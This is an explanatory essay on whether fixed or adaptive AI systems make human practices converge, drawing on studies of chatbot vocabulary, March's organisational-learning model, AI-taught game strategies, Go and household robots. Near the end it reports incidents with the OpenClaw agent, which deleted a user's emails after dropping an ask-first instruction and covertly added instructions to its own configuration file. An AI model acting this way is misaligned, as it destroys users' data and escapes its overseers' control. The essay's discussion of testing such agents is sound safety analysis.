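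Podcasts can't show whether speakers got the words from a chatbot or from other people. An experiment by the same researchers gives clearer evidence of direct influence. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The participants then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

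This effect is about as large as the one people have on each other in conversation. A chatbot's wider influence would come from its position in the social network. A talkative colleague affects a few dozen people and picks up some of their words in return, whereas a popular chatbot repeats the same preferences to millions, which makes it a stubborn agent in the terms of the opinion models. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network, in which a speaker who never changes their word has far more influence at a hub, connected to many others, than at a random place. The word also reaches people who have never met the speaker.

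Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether people repeat an AI's words when they later talk about work. They asked 97 people to answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which was instructed to be either warm or formal. An interviewer who did not know which version they had used then talked with them for about five minutes about how a team should handle complaints. To account for vocabulary that anyone would use after doing the task, the researchers compared each person's speech with the words they had seen from ChatGPT and with the words someone in the other group had seen.

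On average, each utterance contained 3.00 of the words the person had seen and 2.79 of the words from the other group. The difference was statistically significant but was only about one extra word in every five utterances. The answers were about how a team should work, so the extra words might reflect a change in approach, but people may also have repeated phrases without changing their minds.

In a second experiment, Riedl and colleagues gave 20 teams a 40-minute puzzle and a voice assistant that played recorded messages at set times. The recordings could not respond to anyone, so the assistant was about as fixed as an agent can be. If the assistant said "gems", a team that had been saying "diamonds" might switch. After it named one of the puzzle's main features, the share of mentions that used its term rose by about 6 percentage points. The increase was 15 points with a human-sounding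 voice and useful hints, and close to zero with a robotic voice and useless ones. People were selective, at least about the terms that mattered most to the task. The assistant was still taking part, so these results show its influence on what teammates said to each other, but not whether that influence lasted after it had gone.

### Bias and similarity after the AI has gone

People may also pick up an AI's judgements, as they did from the slightly biased systems in Glickman and Sharot's study. If many people used the same biased system, they could all come to share its errors. But a change in each person's judgement does not show that people have become more alike, because that depends on how much their judgements differed at the start.

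AI can also have lasting effects on people without drawing them toward its own behaviour. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes research by Treiman, Ho and colleagues using the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People who thought their choices would help train an AI set an example for it by rejecting unfair offers more often. According to Ho, they kept rejecting more of these offers later, when there was no AI to train.

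Research on creative work comes closer to showing steamrolling. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Creative Scar without Generative AI* (2026), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, shows that people's work stays more alike after they lose access to AI. The podcast and picture-game studies did not measure whether similarity carries over in this way. To count as steamrolling in the strict sense, the later work would also have to be closer to what the AI produces.

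### From words to ways of working

There is fairly strong evidence that people who share an AI and leave choices to it tend to produce more similar text and code. Experiments also provide good evidence that people pick up an AI's words within minutes, although participants didn't have to give up anything to use a word such as "mug". An editor might start to sound like a chatbot without changing how they organize unread manuscripts.

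These studies do not show that people keep an assistant's habits when they organise their work without it, which the claim about workflows requires. Burtch's contestants, for example, may choose 42 only because an assistant types it. Researchers could ask regular users of coding assistants to write a program with the assistant switched off, then compare the results with programs by people who have never used one. If the regular users' programs were more alike and closer to the assistant's defaults, their own way of working would have changed.

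The histories of "delve" and 42 suggest that a machine's influence might last in small routine choices that nobody thinks about. People may resist it mainly where it is noticeable or embarrassing. Speakers had a reason to drop "delve" once other people recognised it as a sign of AI. Hardly anyone minds which seed a program uses, and the share of 42 kept rising for years while AI companies replaced one model after another.

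## Whether convergence stops people finding better ways

If nearly every programmer picks 42 as a random seed, nobody's program gets worse. Convergence matters more when some ways of working are better than others and people don't yet know which. The fifth claim about steamrolling is that people stop looking for better ways, and the sixth is that they lose something as a result. If the accountants, the architects and the publisher all sort by kind, perhaps none of them will find a better arrangement than the robot's.

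### Learning from a shared code

The best argument for both claims comes from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). The paper distinguishes exploration from exploitation, which means getting better at what one already does. Exploitation tends to crowd out exploration because its rewards are quicker and more certain. To study the consequences, March simulated an organisation with 50 members and a "code" of shared rules and accepted beliefs.

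In the simulation, the world consists of 30 facts, each of which is either true or false. One might be that manuscripts go missing less often on a desk than in a drawer. Each member starts out right, wrong or undecided about each fact, with equal probability, so the average member is right about ten of them. The code starts out undecided about everything. Two things then happen in every round:

1. Where a member disagrees with the code, the member adopts the code's view with probability $p_1$. Members ignore the code wherever it is undecided.
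2. The code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. Where most of them disagree with it, it switches to their view with probability $1-(1-p_2)^k$, where $k$ is the number of them who disagree minus the number who don't.

Members never check a belief against the world and never talk to one another, so all learning passes through the code. Eventually the members and the code have the same beliefs about every fact, though some of those beliefs may be wrong.

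March ran each version 80 times and found that an organisation ended up knowing more when its members conformed slowly. Only 1% of disagreements with a settled view of the code survive two rounds when $p_1$ is 0.9, compared with 81% when it is 0.1. Quick conformers gain at first, because the code is usually more accurate than they are. But they drop correct beliefs before the code can pick them up, and the code can improve only by drawing on people who differ from it. The organisations that ended up knowing the most, by a wide margin, had a code that updated quickly and members who conformed slowly.

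A group that mixed fast and slow conformers did better than a group whose members all conformed at the mixed group's average speed. Before everyone agreed, the slow members supplied most of the new knowledge, and the fast ones benefited most from it. Individuals therefore have no personal incentive to be slow, even though the group benefits from having slow members.

Replacing some members with newcomers also helped when people conformed quickly. The newcomers knew less on average than the members they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the code already.

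### A code that never learns

The tidying robot is like a code that never learns ($p_2 = 0$), except that it starts with a rule. In March's set-up, such a code would stay undecided forever and influence nobody, so we have to give it some beliefs to start with. Suppose it is right about 24 of the 30 facts and wrong about the other six. Everyone will end up with the same beliefs as the code, including the six wrong ones. About 17 of the 50 members had the right answer on each of those six at the start, and all of them eventually give it up.

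With the code fixed, March's warning about fast conformity no longer applies. The code doesn't learn from members who conform slowly, so the speed of conformity affects only how soon members reach 24. Fast conformity would even help, since the average member starts at 10. What the organisation ends up knowing depends entirely on what the maker built into the code. Members would be better off with the fixed code unless one that learned from them would have got past 24.

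The fixed code does much worse if the world changes. In one of March's simulations, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every round. If the fixed code starts out right about 80% of the facts, the share it is right about after $t$ rounds is, on average,

$$0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.96^t$$

This comes to 61% after 25 rounds and 54% after 50, little better than a coin toss. March's learning code declined similarly once everyone agreed with it, because it had nobody left to learn from. Replacing a tenth of the members every round prevented this. With a fixed code, newcomers would make no lasting difference, because they would give up the fresh knowledge they brought.

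So March's model supports the fifth claim, but largely because its members can't find anything out for themselves. The publisher's staff, by contrast, notice when a manuscript goes missing, and they can try another shelf and tell the architects how it went. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to March's simulation, finds that unconstrained experimentation greatly helps an organisation learn, as long as it isn't carried to excess. It also finds that low staff turnover offsets some of the harm from fast conformity. A robot that everyone follows would therefore do less damage to learning if people kept experimenting, but the model can't show whether they would.

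Later simulations had machines do some of the exploring. In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021) modelled organisations in which people and machine learning systems contribute knowledge. Relying on the machines' knowledge could help an organisation cope with a changing environment, but only if it invested heavily in setting up the systems and coordinated them properly with its people. In *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, Sturm (2023) adds that such systems can take over pursuing unorthodox ideas, so people have less need to do it. Aligning what people and machines learn mostly helped, but it did harm under certain conditions.

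When people explore less, their organisation can still explore as much as before, but only if it has a machine that keeps learning. If the staff rely on a robot with a fixed rule to find better arrangements, the organisation stops looking for them.

### A strategy that outlived the machines

A machine may also have searched for better strategies before people start using it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people would adopt a strategy a machine had found and keep using it once the machine was gone. Their experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that converging on a machine's way is a loss.

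The 1,155 participants each played a game on a network of 12 points joined by arrows. Following an arrow earned or cost a set number of points, from −50 to +400, and players had ten moves to collect as many points as they could. They could see only the arrows leading from where they were. The obvious approach was to avoid losses and go back and forth along arrows worth 200, for at most 2,000 points. But anyone who accepted three losses of 50 reached a part of the network where arrows paid 400. Seven moves there brought the total to

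$$7 \times 400 - 3 \times 50 = 2{,}650$$

People rarely took a loss early to earn more later. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all." First-generation players grew more averse to losses as they practised, so a little more time would probably not have helped them. A small neural network, trained by trial and error on 1,000 of the game's networks, also began with the short-sighted approach but found the better one in about five minutes.

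Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, trained machines took three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, knowing that some might be machines but not which ones. The player watched the chosen player solve four networks, copied the moves, and then tried the same networks alone. Each player then solved four new networks without help, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. Apart from this practice, no player met the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

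In nine of the fifteen mixed populations, at least one person in every later generation used the machines' strategy successfully. In the other six, people picked it up at first but had lost it by the end. Among the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found the strategy unaided and four others learned it from that person.

Across the experiment, 87% of people chose the teacher with the highest score. In the first generation that could learn from machines, 90% chose a machine. By the last generation of the mixed populations, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine rather than to a person in the first generation.

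In the generations that could learn from others, players in the mixed populations scored on average 309 points more than players in the human-only populations. The advantage was about 405 points in the generation taught directly by machines and 229 in the last generation. Their moves also matched the machines' choices more often, even in the last generation. After learning from a demonstrator, about 40% of them described the strategy of accepting losses in their own words, compared with 2% in the human-only populations. Many understood the strategy well enough to explain it and use it on networks they had never seen.

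This is good evidence for at least the part of the fourth claim about people moving toward the machine. The machines had finished learning before the experiment began, so the influence ran one way, and it lasted through several generations of people who had never encountered a machine. It is less clear whether the populations also became more like one another, because the human-only populations were already much alike, with 14 of the 15 never finding the better strategy. In some populations, the machines replaced one common habit with a better one.

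For this task, the result counts against the sixth claim, because people converged on a machine's way and earned more by doing so. It also weakens the fifth claim, which depends on people continuing to explore without a machine. The people without machines hardly explored the better paths.

### When people adopt a machine's discovery

Brinkmann and colleagues give three conditions for a machine to have this kind of lasting effect. Its strategy must be hard for people to discover, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has not met the second condition. Scientists use its predictions, but it has not given them a new intuition for how proteins fold.

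The researchers explored these conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents, some of which could be machines in the early stage. The human-like agents made ten attempts each and devoted only about 1% of them to the better strategy, so 400 such agents would try it about 40 times in total. If each of those tries had a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 4%. Five machines that made 1,000 attempts each, split evenly between the two strategies, would have a 92% chance.

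Even after it was found, the strategy did not spread or last if agents often failed to learn it from others. The same happened if agents could not tell who was doing well, either because they paid too little attention to scores or because luck affected the scores too much.

The tidying robot probably fails at least two of the conditions. Sorting by kind is easy to learn, but anyone could have thought of it, and the publisher's staff have no score to show whether it works better than their old system. If they adopt it, it will probably be because the robot won't stop doing it. Brinkmann and colleagues studied people who chose a machine's way because it was better, so their result is little evidence about people who gradually adopt a machine's way because the machine won't change.

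The researchers also had to choose the task carefully. In pilot studies, people found the simpler strategies without a machine, and they could not learn or pass on the more complicated ones. The final version was between these in difficulty. It is unknown how many real problems fall in that range.

A bigger limitation is that the task had a known best strategy that never changed. The researchers removed about 9% of the networks they generated because the short-sighted approach did better on them than a simple rule of always seeking losses. A player who had learned to accept losses therefore never met a network where doing so was clearly a mistake. The experiment can't show what would happen if the arrows worth 400 disappeared in the fourth generation. Players might notice at once, or they might go on accepting losses because the best players before them had. No first-generation person left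 a lasting line of pupils, which did no harm here but could have done if one of them had known something useful for the new conditions.

Small populations also lose good ideas by accident, as the six that forgot the strategy did. A machine's strategy would probably last longer with more people to pass it on, so wide adoption is more valuable if the strategy remains good and more dangerous if it becomes outdated.

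### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Programs have played better than any human since 2016, and most professionals now study with them. Some of the strongest programs learned entirely by playing against themselves, so people have learned a great deal from them without influencing them in return. If one-way influence stopped people from exploring, Go would be a likely place to see it.

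*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move with the best alternative. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

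To measure novelty, the researchers found the point in each game where the sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in their records. This point should come later as records accumulate, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier than the long-term trend predicted. The new moves were also better. Before superhuman programs, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, compared with 0.09 points lower afterwards.

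Shin and colleagues found several signs that memorising the programs' moves doesn't fully explain the players' improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, by which time 99% of games had left every known sequence. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations.

Access to the programs seems to have caused much of the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of decisions by elite chess players, describes an earlier natural experiment in which Korean Go players doing military service could not use the new software. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Among players in general, the young gained considerably more than the old.

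None of this rules out convergence, because a move can be new to history and still be the one everyone is playing this year. There is evidence that players have moved closer to the programs. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), human moves over 300 years of games increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor, and the match rate rose steeply after such a program became public in 2017. Choi and colleagues (2025) found that players had converged on fewer patterns.

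In the longest record, by contrast, the diversity of Go openings rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He measured diversity as the effective number of openings, which is eight if players use eight openings equally often and lower if they favour some of them. Diversity was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the pace had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level.

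Human players were already narrowing the variety of play before the machines came. Beheim describes an opening move that was becoming popular until 1996, when the great player Go Seigen judged it a poor choice. It soon vanished from professional play, although it had been winning a respectable share of games. Diversity also declined as many small groups of people who played each other merged into a few large ones. A comparison that assumes human players were inventive until the machines came would therefore start from the wrong baseline.

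The first two moves are a small part of a game, so Beheim's results don't contradict the finding about fewer patterns. Players could choose a wider range of openings and then continue in more similar ways.

The newest study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), measures how complicated the games became by their "strategic tension", the degree to which the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues had KataGo predict who would end up controlling each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. Tension is high when a single move can affect many of them at once.

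In professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly steady until about 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals now leave more of the board unresolved, as Go programs do. General improvement probably doesn't explain the rise, because higher-ranked players have lower tension than lower-ranked ones. Superhuman programs can't account for all of it either, because it began eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincided with earlier, weaker programs.

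Their measure describes the average game and does not compare players, so it cannot show whether professionals became more alike. It suggests that professionals moved toward the programs' style by taking on harder positions, which they handle less well than programs do. In games that were still close, the professionals made serious errors on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of tournament programs.

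Together, the Go studies provide evidence that people converge on a machine's behaviour, but little evidence that they then stop exploring. Professionals improved and tried new moves earlier. Whether their play became more or less varied depends on which part of the game one measures.

But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. Every game has a winner, so players can tell whether a new idea works, and surprising an opponent gives them an advantage. The programs are also far better than any person. These conditions are missing when a robot puts a calculator in the wrong drawer.

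Go's conditions are also mostly stable. In the twentieth century, organisers began giving the second player extra points to make up for moving second. This let the second player be less aggressive and forced the first player to be less defensive. A program trained before such a change and never updated could go on recommending openings suited to the old rules.

### When variety is worth paying for

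Convergence can bring benefits. People who copied an AI's answers in creative tasks produced better work with less effort. Common practices also help people work together. A temporary worker who knew where things were in one of the three offices would know where to look in the other two. Sometimes the benefit comes from everyone sharing a practice, and it hardly matters which one. Fixed agents that always cooperate can also help people cooperate, though in models that Han and colleagues cite, the benefit depends on how strongly people imitate whoever is doing best.

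Against this, people may lose practices that suited them, and they may miss discoveries that come from doing things differently. The first loss affects each office separately. If the publisher needs its manuscripts left out for eight days, putting them away after five hurts the publisher, however much the same rule helps the accountants. The second loss affects everyone, and its size depends on how many people need to keep experimenting to make such discoveries.

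Suppose 1,000 offices use the same robot and there is a better way to sort that none of them knows. An office that experiments for a year loses five days of work and has a 5% chance of finding it. Once one office has found it, all 1,000 can copy it and save a day each. If $k$ offices experiment, the expected net gain in days is

$$1000\left(1 - 0.95^k\right) - 5k$$

If no office experiments, the gain is zero. If they all do, they will almost certainly find the better way but lose about 4,000 days overall. The expected gain is highest, at about 675 days, when 45 offices experiment. So most of the offices could sort exactly as the robot does without harming discovery, as long as a few experimented.

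It would be hard to find 45 offices willing to experiment. Each would give up five days for a 5% chance of saving itself one, so it would do better to wait for another office to experiment, just as March's members had no reason to conform slowly. Someone would have to pay these offices or give them another reason to experiment. The calculation also assumes that offices can recognise a better method and copy it. If they can't, a discovery helps only the office that made it, and none of the experiments is worthwhile. This is one reason to expect variety to help more in Go, where players publish their games and everyone can see who won, than in offices that never compare methods.

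When circumstances change, a good common practice can become a bad one, so it becomes more useful to have somebody trying alternatives. But change also shortens the time for which any discovery is useful. Variety is most valuable when conditions change often enough to make old methods fail but slowly enough for people to benefit from new ones.

Competition can make variety worthwhile for a single firm too. In a second model, March considered how likely each rival is to come first when their results vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose their results follow a bell curve, and one firm adopts a tool that raises its average by half a standard deviation (a measure of spread) but halves the spread of its results. Its chance of beating a single rival rises from 50% to 67%. Against 100 rivals, however, its chance of coming first falls from about 1% to 0.06%, because beating that many takes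 an exceptional result, and the tool makes those rare.

The same tool also makes the firm less likely to come last. For the accountants, who mainly need to avoid mistakes, that is a good trade. For the publisher, it depends on the job. Choosing manuscripts in a reliable, ordinary way might make it miss bestsellers, but filing invoices that way won't.

People may already separate the two to some extent. In the Kaggle contests, convergence mostly affected variable names and routine steps, which is roughly where it does the least harm.

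## Agents that change with their users, and what this costs

When a machine never changes, people have to do all the adapting, so an obvious remedy is a machine that adapts too. Kuehn and colleagues call their version of this "coexistence". An agent coexists with people if its interactions with them and their surroundings stay reciprocal and meaningful. They count interactions as meaningful if, in the long run, everyone involved judges the system to be at least as good as it would have been without the interaction.

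### The definition

In simplified notation, the condition that Kuehn and colleagues set is

$$Q_O^{\text{with}}(t') \ge Q_O^{\text{without}}(t')$$

The left side is the quality of the system at a later time $t'$, as judged by an observer $O$, if the agent, the person and their environment all keep shaping one another. The right side is its quality if only the person and the environment shape each other. The inequality must hold at every $t'$ after some horizon $T_S$, with both the person and the agent as the observer $O$. The two sides may be equal, so an agent that makes no difference to the system's quality after $T_S$ would satisfy it.

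Kuehn and colleagues add two properties. A coexisting agent is situated, meaning it uses what is particular to its own place and people, and mutable, meaning it keeps adapting its behaviour while influencing everyone else's.

Their formula for "situated" requires an agent to produce higher quality in its own system than it would in a different one. Identical robots in all three offices can't meet this requirement, because the publisher would have to score higher than the accountants and the accountants higher than the publisher. But comparing scores between offices can mislead. Suppose a robot fitted to the publisher raises quality there from 3 to 5 out of 10, and would raise it at the accountants' from 7 to 8. The robot helps the publisher more, but it fails the test because 5 is less than 8. Comparing it with an ordinary robot in the same office would avoid this problem.

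The formula for "mutable" also makes slightly the wrong comparison. It compares mutual change in one place with a case where different people elsewhere shape the agent but it does not shape them. The argument about stagnant agents depends on a comparison with a robot in the same office whose behaviour is fixed. The formula also includes in the definition the claim that mutual change works better, which only experience with such robots could show.

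### Absence and removal

Kuehn and colleagues specify neither the quality function nor the time horizon. They have a reason not to judge an agent too early, since one that tries new behaviour may make things worse before it makes them better. But if nobody fixes a date in advance, no bad experience could count as evidence against an agent. If the publisher's staff had been miserable for three years, the maker could still say that the benefits would begin in the fourth.

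It is also unclear what the agent's own point of view would be. It could be the robot's score on its task, but Kuehn and colleagues point out that a robot can do its chores efficiently while frustrating the people it works for. Such a score would also always favour having the robot, because an absent robot does no chores.

The person's point of view has a different weakness. Kuehn and colleagues believe that people form their goals by working with an agent, rather than knowing in advance what they want from it. This is plausible, since few offices could say what they want from a tidying robot before using one. But if the publisher's staff have come to prefer the system the robot taught them, they will approve of the robot even if it has thoroughly steamrolled them.

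The most practical difficulty is choosing what to compare the agent with. The equation compares it with no interaction, but Kuehn and colleagues' verbal description compares it with removing the agent. Suppose the publisher's staff rate their way of working at 8 out of 10 before the robot arrives and at 6 a year later. They send it back, and the rating drops to 4 because half of them have forgotten the old system. The robot seems to raise the rating by 2 points compared with removing it, but lowers it by 2 compared with never having bought it.

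If the rating climbs back to 8 in the year after removal, measuring for long enough will correct the mistaken conclusion that removal is harmful. But if the people who knew the old system have left and the rating stays at 4, removal will look harmful however long the measurement lasts. The comparison therefore has to include ratings from before the robot arrived, or from similar offices that never had one.

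Something like this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed access to GPT-4o for most users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 protest posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some people had built their working methods around its quirks, and one called the loss "a huge blow to business". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

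The posts came from only 381 accounts, but they are good evidence that removing the model hurt the people who wrote them. They can't show whether building a business around one model was wise.

### Users as designers

Kuehn and colleagues would treat users as designers to bring about coexistence. They borrow the idea from research through design, an approach in which a design is never finished and people keep revising it as they live with it. Users know their situation better than any engineer does, so they should keep shaping the agent after delivery.

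In one example, the tidying robot keeps misidentifying objects in a dim room. It asks for help, someone turns on the lamp, and the robot learns that light improves its performance. This takes much less work than having a technician retrain the robot on pictures taken in different light, but the person has also changed the room to suit the robot. The interaction is reciprocal because the robot learns too, but it could still lead every office to leave its lights on.

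They also propose keeping foundation models, large models trained on broad data, outside the agent. A robot could consult one for a first guess or for ideas to try, without basing everything it does on the model's generic knowledge. The robot's behaviour would develop through evolutionary algorithms, which keep a diverse set of candidate solutions, modify them and select among them. People would guide the selection by stating preferences or giving demonstrations.

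At the publisher, the outside model might suggest filing by kind. The robot would try that, along with filing by author and by stage of reading. If the staff kept undoing the filing by kind and by author, the robot would develop variations on filing by stage, but keep some alternatives in reserve in case the office changed. Kuehn and colleagues propose these methods as directions for research, and their paper doesn't describe a robot that combines them.

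### A drone that people teach to sense them

The closest thing to a working example is a small drone that Joseph La Delfa, who co-wrote the paper, designed for his doctorate. At first it can only hover. The user wears sensors on both hands, and holding the hands still for a few seconds creates an invisible sphere at that position relative to the drone. From then on, the drone can detect a hand inside the sphere and follow it. The spheres move with the drone, so users decide where it can sense their hands while they fly it.

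La Delfa gave such drones to three housemates for a month. In his thesis, *Cultivating Mechanical Sympathy* (2023), he reports that the housemates shaped what the drones could and could not sense more than they programmed them to perform actions. He calls the resulting bodily understanding between a person and a machine "mechanical sympathy".

In a post for Bitcraze (2025), the company that makes the drone, La Delfa gives two reasons not to make the drone sense hands everywhere. People learn how to communicate with a machine by knowing the limits of what it can sense, and a machine that senses only what it needs can run on less data and computing power.

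The study shows that people without special training can reshape a machine over several weeks and learn from doing so. But it involved three people in one home, and the drone had no household job by which to judge its performance. The drone also changed only when someone deliberately changed it, which makes it much easier to follow than a robot that adapts automatically to people's behaviour.

KTH and Bitcraze have since opened the approach to more people. The research centre Digital Futures describes a six-day "Drone Gymnasium" where visitors used physical accessories and expert guidance to create their own interactions with drones.

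### Robots that learn a household

Other researchers have been building robots that adapt to particular people, usually with a narrower aim than coexistence. The robot in *CarryOn* (2026) remembers what its users like from one conversation to the next. In one test, a real robot arm made sandwiches for people who changed their minds, and it followed the revised preference in 20 of 24 steps.

*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a feeding robot that people can adjust by speaking or typing. A language model turns each request into a change in the robot's program. The developers tried it at home for five days with two community researchers.

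Much of the other work takes place in simulation. *COOPERA* (2025) studies robots that assist simulated people over several days. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that current robot models struggle to follow personal preferences without extra training on examples.

Learning from users can also make a robot worse. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested robots that learn from one correction after another. With the older methods, performance fell as the robots picked up irrelevant features. If an editor moved a manuscript lying beside a red mug, the robot might learn to treat the mug as relevant. The paper's method avoided this decline. Participants watched the robot in simulation for safety, because some of the older methods made the arm move erratically.

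Agents also don't need to personalize everything. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) found that knowing a household's habits helps a robot find some objects but not others, so its robot combines those habits with patterns common across households.

*Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent study of users as designers. Ten families each helped plan a mobile robot that would remind them about routines such as homework and brushing teeth. Eight of them then had the robot at home for four days. It went to places where a routine usually happened, took a picture, and spoke if the conditions in the family's plan were met. It gave 77 reminders in total, 49 of them without anyone asking.

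Parents were glad to nag less, and several families thought the children took reminders better from the robot. But the plan stayed the same once the robot was in the home, so even a robot designed around a household can be out of date within days. Five of the eight families departed from their normal schedule within the four days. One family moved dinner to the patio, where the robot could not easily remind anyone about phones. In another, a sick daughter practised the violin less.

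The study also shows that "the user" may be several people who want different things. Most reminders the families planned were for the children. One boy took his iPad upstairs, where the robot couldn't follow, perhaps to avoid reminders about screen time. A robot that learned from this household would have to choose whether to learn from the parents or from him.

*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a longer test. People who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a realistic home, and will choose the tasks themselves on the last visit.

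### The case for a machine that stays the same

People can learn to work well with a machine if they can predict it. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a guide robot over three weeks. One participant worked out that when the robot stopped and made small movements, it was looking for a way round an obstacle, so she learned to wait. Participants, including one man who had resisted at first, left more to the robot as they came to understand it. If the robot's movements had meant something different each week, this knowledge would have been useless.

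An update can invalidate such knowledge even when it improves the machine. The classic demonstration is *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). In its experiment, online workers decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. They could also have the correct answer worked out for them, but this earned nothing. So they had to learn which boxes the AI got wrong, for instance blue squares.

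Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the updated AI made mistakes only on some of the boxes it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. If it made new kinds of mistake, they did worse than teams that kept the old, less accurate AI.

The payoffs make it easy to see why. Take 100 boxes and a worker who accepts the advice on exactly the 80 where the AI is right, which earns \$3.20. Suppose the new version is right on 85 boxes, but on only 68 of those 80. If the worker carries on as before, the earnings are

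$$68 \times \$0.04 - 12 \times \$0.16 = \$0.80$$

The update improved the AI but cost the worker three quarters of the money. Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which here is $68/80 = 0.85$. When they trained one simple model for predicting hospital deaths on more data, its overall performance improved, but compatibility was only 0.40. Penalising new errors during training made updates more compatible, and the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly.

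Recent evidence from chatbots also suggests this. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found that ratings in negative reviews of a chatbot app varied between versions, and that reviewers often compared the new version unfavourably with an earlier one. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes that users typically have no say in updates, no record of what changed and no way to decline them.

But an update can also lead people to break old habits. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed how 7,955 people in the WildChat records worded their requests. Most settled into habits within three to five conversations. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording began to vary about as much as a new user's. They had chosen to try the new model, so they may already have been inclined to experiment.

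Zhu and colleagues also found that users did not converge on a common way of phrasing requests. Each kept to habits that grew out of their own first attempts. This counts against steamrolling, at least in phrasing, because users developed many different routines even though the machine was predictable.

Most of this evidence concerns updates imposed by a maker. A robot that stops moving manuscripts because an editor asked it to has changed in a way the editor expects. The need for predictability is therefore a weaker argument against a robot that changes when its users tell it to, like the drone, than against one that learns from watching them and changes without notice.

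### Testing a machine that keeps changing

A maker can test a fixed robot once and have some confidence that the next thousand will behave the same way. If each robot keeps learning, the test covers only how the tested robot behaved that day. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and published in a 2026 version) makes this objection to open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to understand. Kuehn and colleagues consider open-endedness essential to coexistence, so the objection applies directly to their proposal.

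Let $R_t(a)$ be the harm that a tester at time $t$ expects from an output $a$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that is acceptable. One-time testing fails if there are two later outputs, $a_{t'}$ and then $a_{t^*}$, such that

$$R_t(a_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(a_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

The first output passes its test but does not represent later ones. This is a serious worry for open-ended systems because, by definition, some later outputs will always be harder to predict than earlier ones. Sheth and colleagues conclude that such systems cannot maximise safety, speed and novelty all at once.

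They give examples from OpenClaw, an AI agent that already has some of these features. In one reported incident, its working memory filled up and it dropped an instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting a user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another, the agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

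A robot that misplaces a calculator is much less alarming. Sheth and colleagues accept that low-stakes uses can tolerate more exploration, but they list robotics among the high-stakes ones. Their remedies include continual testing and keeping a system close to behaviour already known to be safe. The second remedy would also restrict the new behaviour that coexistence is supposed to encourage. A maker could compromise by letting a robot learn where things go but not letting it change how fast its arm moves or which cupboards it may open.

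Kuehn and colleagues expect varied local groups of people and agents to be innovative and considerate. They support this with *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (2024), which argues that groups of AI agents can develop cooperative behaviour on their own. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in controlled settings is not evidence of reliable safety, and that group dynamics can also amplify failures. This reply seems right for household robots, since nobody has yet observed a large population of them adapting to different homes.

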